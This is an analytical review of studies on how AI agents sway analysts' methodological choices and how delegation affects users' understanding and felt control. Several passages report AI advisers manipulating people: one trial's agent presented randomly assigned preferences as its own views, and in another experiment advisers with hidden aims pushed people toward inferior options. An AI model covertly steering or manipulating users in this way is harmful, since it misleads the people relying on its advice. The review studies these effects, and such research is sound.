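Herdağdelen and colleagues measured the agent's influence by what they call the flip rate:

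flip rate = P(analyst chooses A if the agent favours A) − P(analyst chooses A if the agent favours B)

If analysts follow the agent equally often in both directions, this is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. The trial's estimate was also 72 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin determined 72 per cent of the choices. In the other 28 per cent, the analyst would have chosen the same option whatever the agent favoured. Half of those, or 14 per cent of all choices, matched the agent's preference by chance, and adding them to the 72 per cent gives 86 per cent.

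### Persuasion or lack of interest

Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change. Cornelißen reports that in 77 per cent of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. In 39 per cent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants agreed with the agent, they may therefore sometimes have been accepting a reasonable suggestion about something they hadn't thought much about.

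But the agent also changed participants' minds. According to 新智元, participants stated a preference before the agent gave its own in 38 cases. They switched in 60 per cent of the cases where the agent disagreed and in 6 per cent of those where it agreed. The percentages are rough because there were so few cases, but the difference is too large to dismiss. One participant had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent argued for a different option on two of the decisions, the participant told it to go ahead with its recommendation.

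*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But a trial of 50 people could have missed a moderate difference. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis, and they knew the methods but were new to the subject. An agricultural economist might have had firm views about whether yield per hectare was the right measure. The housing analyst might be harder to sway about which rent records to drop if she has worked with them for years.

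The trial may also exaggerate how hard an ordinary agent pushes, since this one was told to take a side. But ordinary agents have preferences too. Without assigned views, the agent chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, Cornelißen reports. In normal use, a model with a consistent preference would push all analysts the same way, rather than in different directions as the coin flips did in the trial.

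IT之家 reports that the researchers warned this could create a false consensus. Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly on a decision. Three of them would all choose the same option 25 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5³). If each had an 86 per cent chance of following the same agent's preference, all three would agree about 64 per cent of the time (0.86³ + 0.14³). A board that received three matching reports might mistake them for three independent opinions.

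### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54 per cent of participants recommended doing so, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured closing the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = .069). They also tested whether the agent could get participants to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, and found an effect of 23 points, which was also not significant (p = .110). With only about 25 people in each randomly assigned group, the trial could easily have missed real effects of this size.

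Participants also had less left to decide by then, because once they had an estimate, the board's threshold of 3 to 4 per cent largely settled the recommendation. The agent could therefore influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This supports the idea that an agent can steer the conclusion by steering the steps, but the evidence is less firm than the evidence that it steered the steps themselves.

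Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing an analysis that suits their results, and registering it late gives less protection. This matters little for an effect of 72 points, and the two weaker results were not significant.

Analysts who worked without the agent made serious errors more often. 新智元 reports that 11 others chose to do the task without AI, and that a blind review found serious errors of method or coding in 6 of their analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap in errors, even with such a small group (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .0005). But these 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or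 effort.

If the agent did prevent errors such as coding mistakes, that would not reduce its influence on choices between valid options, such as the two measures of productivity. It could protect an analyst from invalid results and still determine which of several valid results she reported. A reviewer who looked only for mistakes would find nothing to object to. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) similarly argues that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on choices its author barely considered.

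### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, 52 per cent of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, including 35 per cent who, according to 新智元, considered it mostly or entirely their own. Participants also rated their confidence in the conclusion from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who agreed with the agent on all four analytical decisions averaged 71, and those who disagreed at least once averaged 73.

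The survey then asked participants, who could no longer see their conversation with the agent, why they had chosen each option over the alternative. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their explanations often left out the agent's part.

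People who left the agent out of their answers may still have known that it influenced them. They were asked in the survey for reasons, and a doctor explaining why she prescribed a drug will cite the evidence for it without naming the colleague who told her about it. A participant could have repeated the agent's argument because she had checked it and found it convincing. Asking who first suggested each option would have better tested whether participants knew where their choices came from.

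Their feeling of ownership wasn't clearly wrong either. The agent had only a modest direct influence on the recommendation they rated, and almost half of them did not call it more their own. Those who did may have underestimated how much the earlier decisions had already determined. Still, the survey supports Turner's conclusion that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly measures its influence.

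Experts also misjudge how much things other than AI influence them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The listing price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. Cornelißen compares the AI agent's early opinions to an anchor, the first number mentioned in a discussion, which tends to pull later estimates towards it. A human colleague who spoke first and argued well might have had a similar effect in the Anthropic trial. The trial didn't include such a colleague for comparison, so it can't show that AI advice is unusually persuasive.

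### Control over execution and influence on the decision

The participants could have chosen otherwise at every step. An analyst who insisted on yield per hectare could have had it, so she had complete control over which measure the analysis used. This is control over execution, meaning that the system does what the user decides. But the agent influenced the decision, in that what the user decided depended on what the agent favoured. Herdağdelen and colleagues' flip rate measures this influence the same way as actual control, as a difference between two probabilities, but with the agent's preference in place of the user's choice.

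An analyst's actual control and the agent's influence on her can both be high because they concern different steps. The coin determined the agent's preference, that preference strongly affected the analyst's choice, and her choice determined the method. Actual control covers only the last step, from her choice to the outcome, so she can have full actual control over a report even though someone who knew how the coin landed could usually have predicted her choice.

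Whether she has lost anything depends on how one regards persuasion. There is a good case that she hasn't. We wouldn't normally say that a scientist had lost control of her work because a colleague convinced her to use a better method. The agent's arguments were honest, and both options were defensible. The analyst had no view about how to weight the farms, so she gave up nothing she valued by accepting a sensible proposal, and she could have rejected it if she had found a flaw. Being open to reasons is part of making decisions well, and a person who couldn't be moved by any argument would not be more in control in any worthwhile sense.

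She has arguably lost something, because in most decisions she would have chosen the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way. She would probably have defended that option with the agent's arguments for it. Her choice depended less on the balance of reasons than on which reasons she happened to hear. When the evidence allows two answers, the choice should rest on the expert's experience and values, but here it rested mostly on the coin. This objection applies even if the agent said nothing false. Cornelißen reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

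The agent also presented a randomly assigned position as its own view, which was not entirely candid. Analysts may have given weight to a capable system's apparent preference as well as to its arguments, but a randomly assigned preference is no evidence that an option is better. The trial therefore does not test persuasion by argument alone, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or just went along.

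The loss is easier to see when an adviser steers people towards a worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Each decision had one option that was best for the person and three inferior ones. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. These advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly 5 to 8, and shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. In those scenarios, 87 per cent of participants still called the adviser helpful when it had only a hidden aim, and 79 per cent did when it also used manipulation tactics, compared with 97.5 per cent for a neutral adviser.

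The decisions were hypothetical, and some participants noticed a possible ulterior motive. But the participants ended up preferring options that served them less well, which is a loss whatever one thinks about persuasion. The farm analysts did not end up with worse methods, so any loss of control must lie in how they came to choose those methods.

A reasonable test is whether an analyst would have made the same choice after hearing the best case for each option. If she would, the agent's argument informed her decision without determining it. The trial did not give analysts both cases, but the flip rate suggests that many of their choices would have failed this test. The objection is weaker for decisions that an analyst knowingly leaves to the agent. The housing analyst who tells her agent to choose the method has decided to delegate, and she can tell her manager so. If she believes that she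 chose the method herself, she may not think to mention that an equally respectable one would have shown no rise in rents.

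## What delegation does to understanding

An analyst can accept an agent's choice of method and still understand it. But if the agent also does the cleaning, the modelling and the checking, she may end up with a report that she can't explain and whose errors she wouldn't recognise. People who worry about this often run three claims together:

- Delegating more leaves people understanding less.
- Feeling more in charge goes with understanding less.
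- Preserving understanding costs output.

Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

### What would test each claim

To find out whether delegation reduces understanding, researchers have to randomly assign people to delegate more or less of the same task, then test what they know. If people choose how much to delegate, those who already know the subject may do more by hand and also score higher, which would make delegation look harmful even if it had no effect.

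To test the claim that people who feel more in charge understand less, a study needs the same people to rate their control and take a test of understanding. The result can depend on which people are compared. Felt control usually falls as a system takes over more steps. If understanding falls too, people who delegate little will feel more in charge and understand more than people who delegate a lot, which is the opposite of the claim.

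The claim could still hold among people who delegate equally. In an invented example, four analysts rate their control out of 10 and take a test marked out of 100. Two do most of the work themselves, rate their control at 8 and 6, and score 65 and 75. The other two delegate most of it, rate their control at 5 and 3, and score 35 and 45. Across all four, ratings and scores have a correlation of 0.61, but in each pair the analyst who feels more in control scores lower.

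To test whether understanding their work reduces people's output, a study needs to compare what they produce in the same time under two ways of working that leave them with different amounts of understanding. The answer also depends on what counts as output, because a finished report with an invalid result may be worse than no report.

A good way to test these claims is to ask people to predict a new case or find an error that nobody has pointed out. Asking them how well they understand their work would not settle any of the claims. A reader can think she follows a fluent report and may discover the gaps only when someone asks what the agent would do with a different file. If one questionnaire asks about both control and understanding, people who tend to give high ratings will also make the two look related. Even a person's good explanation of a choice can be misleading evidence of understanding,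 since most of the analysts in Anthropic's coin-flip trial justified their choices with the agent's own arguments.

### Fewer decisions, fewer errors, less feedback

Delegation is likely to reduce understanding because people build a mental model, a working picture of how something behaves, largely by making decisions, seeing what happens and correcting themselves. Suppose the housing analyst cleans the rental file herself. She has to decide what to do with flats that have no floor area listed. She notices that most of them belong to one landlord, and that the average rent jumps when she removes them. If the agent cleans the file, she doesn't make that decision or see its effect. The information may be in the agent's log, but nothing prompts her to look for it.

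The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, that automation leaves operators to take over when something goes wrong, which is when they need to know the process best. But they develop that knowledge by using it and getting feedback. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

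In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on automation. As systems took over more of the work, people performed better in routine operation and had a lighter workload, but they coped worse when the automation failed and had poorer situation awareness, or knowledge of what was currently happening. These losses, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The findings are only partial evidence about understanding, because a pilot can lose track of the current heading and still know how the autopilot chooses one.

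Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, considered whether such findings apply to office work. They reviewed 52 human-factors papers and concluded that when automation works well, people may come to rely on it and lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity. They caution that most of the research concerns complex technical systems, so it doesn't transfer directly to offices. The recent experiments with AI last an hour or two, so they can show whether people fail to gain understanding, but not whether experienced workers lose what they have.

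### A dataset with a missing label

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals at a large technology company doing a job much like the housing analyst's. Five were data scientists, and the others were software engineers, product managers and designers. They all used the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running a Claude model, and had 30 minutes to build a prototype to predict which employees would leave a company. The technology company had given job applicants several days for the same task.

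The dataset didn't record who had left, so it lacked a label, the column that a model learns to predict. The instructions stated this and asked participants to construct or simulate a label.

If someone simply pastes in the instructions, the agent tends to make a mistake called label leakage, in which it constructs the label from certain columns and then lets the model use the same columns to predict it. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and the agent labels as leavers the 20 who work more than ten hours a week in the evenings. A model trained on data that includes evening hours will soon get all 100 labels right, but only by learning the agent's definition. If 20 people actually left and 4 of them worked long evenings, the model identified 4 of the 20 leavers, the same number that picking 20 employees at random would identify on average. A rent report could go wrong in a similar way if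 the agent filled in missing rents using each flat's distance from the tram line, and then tested whether that distance predicted rent.

Ma and colleagues scored each participant's notebook, a document containing the code and results, for completeness and validity. They assessed understanding on five points, including whether participants could say how they had constructed the label, which columns the model used and whether it had a leakage problem. Two researchers also rated each person's involvement from 1 (the agent worked autonomously) to 5 (the person was fully involved).

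Participants who delegated more tended to finish more of the task but understand less of it. Those who were more involved tended to have less complete notebooks (rank correlation ρ = −0.59) and better understanding (ρ = 0.73). The seven participants with the best understanding completed an average of 30 per cent of the task, compared with 76 per cent for the eleven with the poorest understanding. Two designers completed their notebooks but scored zero for understanding.

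Label leakage affected 11 of the 20 notebooks, all of them among the 15 that contained a trained model, and none of the 11 people responsible noticed it. Ma and colleagues write that participants who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but their figures support this only weakly. Validity averaged 62 per cent for participants who steered the implementation themselves and 52 per cent for those who delegated it. A similar gap between participants with good and poor understanding was not statistically significant. Leakage was also common among participants with more data-science expertise, affecting 4 of the 6 experts who trained a model, compared with 7 of the 9 novices who did.

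Participants chose how much to delegate, so expertise could explain much of the link between involvement and understanding. The four who both steered the method and reviewed the agent's work critically were all experts. But three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. The experts with poor understanding had delegated heavily. One of them gave the job to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

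The scoring may also have exaggerated the conflict between understanding and completion. It seems to have excluded questions about steps a participant had not reached, so people who built less had less to explain. One data scientist scored 100 per cent for understanding with a notebook that was 12.5 per cent complete.

Delegation also cannot explain every missed error. When participants later reviewed a flawed notebook on another question without any AI, none of them noticed that its text interpreted correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, as negative. Some of those who overlooked leakage in their own notebooks might have overlooked it in anyone else's work too.

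Before the session, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those with higher scores were more confident in their output afterwards (ρ = 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. The score combines trust and comfort, so it can't show which of the two is linked to confidence. More expert participants also had higher scores, and their expertise may account for some of the confidence. Even so, these participants' confidence did not indicate which notebooks were sound.

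### Learning a new library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant, rather than letting them choose. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before, which runs several operations at once. The assistant could see their code and write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

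The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on average (p = .010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. The AI group also finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .39). Everyone with AI completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it did not.

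The errors participants encountered are consistent with the idea that people learn from feedback. The median participant encountered three errors without AI and one with it. Those without AI also encountered more errors specific to Trio, which they could fix only by working out how the library behaves. The gap in quiz scores between the two groups was largest on questions about finding errors. But Shen and Tamkin did not vary how many errors participants encountered, so the experiment cannot show that the errors caused the learning.

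Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores. This suggests that thinking about the code matters more than producing it.

Not all participants with access to the assistant delegated to it. Of the 25 whose screens were recorded, only 16 asked it to write code. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways participants used it.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
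|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and used it as the answer | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

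The 12 people who asked about concepts or sought explanations averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. The two highest scorers had also let the AI write their code, so delegating that step did not by itself stop them from learning.

These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have asked better questions. Anthropic, which supported the research, says the analysis of these patterns does not establish a causal link with learning.

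### Writing code or letting an agent edit it

An agent that edits files directly takes over more of the work than an assistant that answers questions. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use such an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic code snippets. Students with the chatbot had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Both groups built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses, without knowing they would be asked questions about their code.

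Students who used the agent produced more accurate games in less time, but understood their code less well. The difference in understanding was large by the usual convention (Cohen's d above 0.8). The table gives the average proportion of correct answers for each type of question.

| What students had to do | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Select names that appeared in their code | 70% | 79% |
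| Recognise which of two equivalent pieces of code was theirs | 59% | 96% |
| Identify what a piece of code was for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if the code changed | 74% | 75% |

The two groups predicted the effects of a change about equally well. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that students with the agent still understood how the website behaved. If the second explanation is right, delegation weakened their knowledge of what was in the code more than their ability to predict what it would do, and repairing the code requires both.

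The loss can last at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41 per cent of the 29 students who had used AI could not recall any line of their own program after 48 hours, compared with 4 per cent of the 26 who had worked without it. But remembering a line is a very limited test of understanding, because people can forget the wording of code they understand.

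*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which AI improved students' essays but made no detectable difference to how much knowledge they gained. But *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a series of randomised trials, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help led to worse performance once people had to work unassisted.

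### Healthcare workers correcting a model's data

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) found no clear difference in understanding between manual and automated work. In the study, 74 healthcare workers, including doctors and nurses, tried to improve a model that predicts type 2 diabetes by changing the data it learned from. Half did this manually, choosing which variables to include and setting limits on their values. The others reviewed problems the system had detected and selected its proposed corrections. Everyone was tested on their understanding of the model before and after the task.

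A direct comparison of how much scores rose in the manual and automated groups showed no sign of a difference (p = .68), so there is no evidence here that manual work taught people more. The rise was significant in the manual group (p = .019) and not in the automated group (p = .093), but that can happen even when two gains are almost the same size.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose scores rise by 0.8 points in the manual group, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.34, and by 0.6 points in the automated group, with a standard error of 0.36. Dividing each gain by its standard error gives 2.35 and 1.67, or p values of about .02 and .10. The difference between the gains is only 0.2 points, and its standard error is larger than either of the others:

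standard error of the difference = √(0.34² + 0.36²) ≈ 0.50

Dividing 0.2 by 0.50 gives 0.4, which corresponds to a p value of about .69. The data would therefore be good evidence that the manual group learned something, but almost no evidence that it learned more than the automated group.

The study doesn't show a trade-off between output and understanding either. The manual group produced more accurate models with no sign of a loss in understanding. In that group, 84 per cent of participants improved on the original accuracy, compared with 67 per cent in the automated group. Manual work did take more effort, because it required more clicks.

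Automation may still have harmed understanding. With 37 people in each group, the study could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Participants in the automated group also decided which corrections to use, so they had not delegated the whole task.

There is fairly good evidence that delegation reduces understanding when people hand over the writing of code and take a test soon afterwards. Two randomised experiments found a substantial loss of understanding, and the study by Ma and colleagues suggests the same for data analysis. The evidence is much weaker for other kinds of work and for effects over months. How people delegate probably matters too, although no one has yet shown this by randomly assigning people to the ways of working that Shen and Tamkin describe.

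### Whether feeling in charge goes with understanding less

Very few studies measure both how much control people feel and how well they do on a test of understanding. The four main experiments, by Ma, Shen, Balepur, Bhattacharya and their colleagues, tested understanding but did not report ratings of felt control. There is therefore almost no direct evidence for or against the claim that people who feel more in charge understand less.

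The closest evidence concerns ownership, which is only a stand-in for the feeling of control. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* found that students who used AI felt less ownership of their programs and also remembered less of them.

Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they used AI, they had less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. These are self-reports, but they fit what one would expect if automation reduces felt control and understanding at the same time.

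People may be quite good at noticing when they understand less. Balepur and colleagues compared students' ratings of their own understanding with their test scores. Students with lower scores tended to rate their understanding lower, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Such ratings are informative about a group, but they leave most of the differences between individuals unexplained, so they can't replace a test.

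In the healthcare study, self-rated understanding rose slightly more in the automated group, by about 5 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Readers might have concluded that automation helped people understand the model if they saw only these ratings, or the opposite if they saw only the test scores within each group.

Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that people can misjudge how involved they are in the work. Participants rated their usual involvement on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the same scale to rate their involvement in the session. Novices rated themselves about one point higher than the researchers did, while experts' ratings were, on average, close to the researchers'. One designer described their way of working as human-led but sent the agent only two prompts, one containing the whole task and the other asking whether the result met the requirements.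 The designer completed the notebook but scored zero for understanding.

This is the kind of person the claim describes, but one case does not establish a general pattern. The ratings were about participants' usual work, and some may work differently on an unfamiliar task. Novices also had less relevant knowledge to start with, so their overestimates may be unrelated to their poor understanding.

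For now, it is safer to treat feeling in charge as weak evidence of understanding than as evidence of a lack of understanding. As people delegate more, both their feeling of being in charge and their understanding probably decline. Among people who delegate equally, nobody knows whether those who feel more in charge understand less, more or about the same.

### What understanding costs in output

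People who avoid AI to protect their understanding can lose time. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students took an average of 11.4 minutes on one task without AI and 5.9 minutes with it. But other ways of protecting understanding may take much less time.

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the 12 AI users who learned about as much as the group without AI took about 23 minutes on average, and the 12 who learned much less took about 24. People who delegated fully, asking only for code, were the fastest at 19.5 minutes. Those who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes, and those who asked the AI to find errors took 31 and scored lowest. These comparisons have the same weakness as the earlier ones, because stronger programmers may have been both quicker and more curious.

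An experiment with beginners also suggests that requiring people to explain an AI's code need not make their programs much worse. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), one group could use AI freely and another also had to explain the AI's code. Their programs scored 92.4 and 89.1 per cent respectively for how well they worked, and the difference was not significant (p = .64). The groups were small enough that a modest loss is still possible, but both did far better than people who wrote the code without AI.

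The strongest evidence that people get less done when they work to understand a task comes from Ma and colleagues, whose participants with good understanding completed less than half as much of the task as the others. The researchers had chosen a task that neither a person nor the model could do adequately alone in 30 minutes, so exploring the data left participants less time to finish the notebook. Those with good understanding might have finished if they had had the several days that job applicants got.

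They completed less, but their notebooks were, if anything, slightly more valid. A company that wanted a sound prediction of who would leave would have gained little from a complete notebook whose model had only learned the agent's definition of leaving. Understanding meant far fewer finished pages in this study, but the study does not show that it meant fewer usable results.

The claim therefore holds for some tasks under tight deadlines, but not as a general rule. In the healthcare study, the people who did more of the work themselves also produced better models. The effect of taking part may depend on whether the person has knowledge the system lacks. A nurse who recognises an impossible blood pressure can improve the data, while a designer new to statistics may only slow the agent down.

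How much delegation helps also depends on whether later tasks are measured. After the first task, Balepur and colleagues gave students 20 minutes to add features to their games. Everyone now had to use the chatbot, so students who had relied on the agent had to work with its code themselves. These students had been clearly ahead on the first task, but they did about as well as the others on the second.

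Balepur and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate two opposing effects on the accuracy of the agent group's new features. On a scale from 0 to 1, starting with better code raised accuracy by about 0.18, while understanding the code less well lowered it by about 0.20. The researchers did not assign understanding at random, so these estimates are less secure than the comparison between the groups. But they suggest that a manager who judged the agent only by the first version of the code would overestimate how much it helps users who later have to change the code themselves.

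## Interface features that change felt control and understanding

People may be able to keep using an agent without losing their understanding if designers change what they see and do while they delegate. An interface might let the housing analyst adjust a result, edit a proposal, read an explanation or review the choices the agent made without asking her. Most studies of such features measured whether people used or liked a system. Fewer measured felt control, and fewer still tested understanding.

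### The right to adjust a result

People often refuse to use a forecasting model once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the maths test percentiles of 20 high school students from nine facts about each student. They knew that a statistical model could make the same predictions with an average error of 17.5 percentiles. Before starting, most of them had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

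When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent did. A second experiment, with 816 people online, also tested smaller adjustments. The model was chosen by 47 per cent of those who couldn't change its forecasts, 71 per cent of those who could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent of those who could adjust them by up to 2.

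Being able to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles gives people very little actual control. If the model forecasts the 60th percentile, a participant fully controls whether the submitted forecast is 62 (1 − 0 = 1), but has no control over whether it reaches 65 (0 − 0 = 0). Someone who moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would cut an average error of 17.5 percentiles to 15.5 at best. The bonus changed only in steps of 5 percentiles, and both errors fall within the same step, so even perfect adjustments would not have earned a typical participant any more money.

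Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over a forecast but not necessarily more of it. Their data fit this conclusion, but they measured choices, satisfaction and errors, and did not ask people how much in control they felt. Some participants may also not have realized how little an adjustment of 2 percentiles could achieve.

Seeing a model's forecast can strongly influence people's answers even when they are free to change it. In the first experiment, one group saw every forecast and could adjust it by any amount. Their answers differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, and who entered their own without seeing the model's.

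Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Demand averaged 190 bikes an hour, and the model was off by about 80. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 51 per cent chose to use it, compared with 74 per cent when they could adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes.

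Letting people adjust the predictions also improved accuracy, mainly because more people were then willing to use the model. Average errors were 128 bikes when participants couldn't change the predictions, 110 when they could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 when they saw every prediction and could change it freely. Even the last group would have done better on average by leaving the predictions alone. But 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, so some people evidently knew something useful that wasn't in the model.

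### Corrections and trust

Users can adjust a single forecast, but their corrections can also teach a system what to do next time. To give this feedback, users have to look for mistakes, and finding them may lower their trust. Dietvorst and colleagues describe an earlier study in which most people were willing to rely on a model they knew nothing about, but became much less willing after seeing it make errors. They were reluctant even when they recognised that it did better than a human forecaster.

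Letting people act on the errors they find may offset this loss. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people made ten forecasts and then learned how well they had done. Those who could change the model's forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose it again than those who had to accept them. The model did not learn from anyone's changes, so the experiment concerns the experience of correcting a system rather than the benefits of improving it.

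Lower trust is sometimes appropriate. If the housing analyst's agent deletes records she wanted to keep, correcting it should make her warier. Harm arises when she starts to reject good work as well, or when she believes the agent has learned from corrections it ignored.

A system can also treat a user's silence as feedback, for example by making fewer suggestions after she ignores several. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, warn that someone who ignores suggestions while busy has not asked for fewer. They recommend that the system propose such changes for the user to accept or decline, because she can't object to a change she hasn't been told about.

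### Editing what the AI proposes

An AI system can offer a set of editable controls instead of a finished result. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) presents Atelier, a photo editor that works this way. A user types a goal, such as making the picture warmer. An AI model picks suitable controls, such as exposure or white balance, sets each to a starting value and places them next to the image. The user can move the sliders, remove them or apply them to another part of the picture.

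Twelve experienced photo editors worked on one picture with these proposals and another without them. Both versions of the software had the usual manual controls, tools for selecting objects and an AI tool for filling in missing areas. Eleven participants preferred the version with proposals and one had no preference. But the twelve rated their control at an average of 5.25 out of 7 with the proposals and 5.83 without. When asked to compare the versions directly, six felt more in control without the proposals, three with them, and three saw no difference.

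The fall in felt control is less certain than the preference. Felt control was one of five ratings that participants gave about control and trust, and its p value of .046 would not be significant after correcting for five tests. If the fall is real, it may be because the proposals made changes harder to undo, in which case participants were right to feel less in control. They rated the ease of undoing or adjusting changes at 5.17 out of 7 with the proposals and 6.00 without, although that difference narrowly missed significance.

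Amin and colleagues give a different explanation. Participants controlled how to adjust each proposal, but the AI had already selected the adjustments on offer. One professional said, "I used my brain a little less", and another participant noticed that he was more likely to accept ideas he would not have had himself. The agent in Anthropic's trial similarly influenced analysts by suggesting an option before they had formed a view.

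In principle, the proposals took away no actual control, since every manual tool was still available, but the proposals were limited. One participant found the effect too weak even with the suggested sliders at their limit, and another couldn't get the program to turn a boat green.

The proposals didn't stop people working by hand. Participants made 26 manual changes a minute with the proposals and 11 without, in sessions of about the same length. Part of the increase may come from how the program counts changes, because a single slider in a proposal can change several settings at once. Still, participants accepted only about a third of the proposals unchanged, so they were not just approving what the AI offered.

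Amin and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they could predict what each control would do and how well they understood the current state of their edit. Neither rating changed significantly, and the study did not test participants' actual understanding. One participant said he would not have discovered on his own that adding orange makes water look more naturally blue. Asking participants to reproduce such an effect later without the AI would show whether they had learned it.

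People preferred the version of Atelier with proposals, even though they felt no more in control and perhaps less, apparently because it helped them explore ideas. Eight of the twelve said it did, and none said so of the version without proposals. Users of the robot arm that Collier and colleagues studied also rarely chose the setting that gave them the most control. A designer who judged Atelier only by felt control would drop a feature that nearly all its users wanted.

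### Who starts the help

The feeling of control may depend on whether the user asks for help or the system offers it unprompted. In the first part of a study of an assistant for exploring data, Khan and colleagues asked 14 people to explore a public dashboard on fatal police use of force in the United States. A hidden researcher played the AI assistant and sent them unrequested messages. Participants used 38 of the 70 messages. Khan and colleagues think the others often came at a bad moment, or that the assistant should have asked first or stayed quiet.

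Pu and colleagues heard similar complaints when they interviewed 12 people who used AI agents daily. The interviewees wanted help they could start themselves and easily ignore. One expected to think "don't tell me what to do" when shown a prominent suggestion.

In an average session with Atelier, participants set up 4.6 sets of controls by hand and got 4.5 by asking the AI, while another 1.5 came from the AI's unrequested proposals. These numbers depend partly on how often the program made unrequested proposals, so they don't show which method people preferred. One participant said it was important to be able to switch the AI off completely.

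These studies show that unrequested help can annoy people, but none of them isolated its effect on felt control. A fair experiment would give everyone the same help at the same point in the task and vary only who started it. It would also have to separate offering help from acting without asking. An analyst who can decline an offer still controls whether the help happens, but she has no such control if the system cleans her file without asking and she can't reverse it.

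### Separate settings for perceiving and acting

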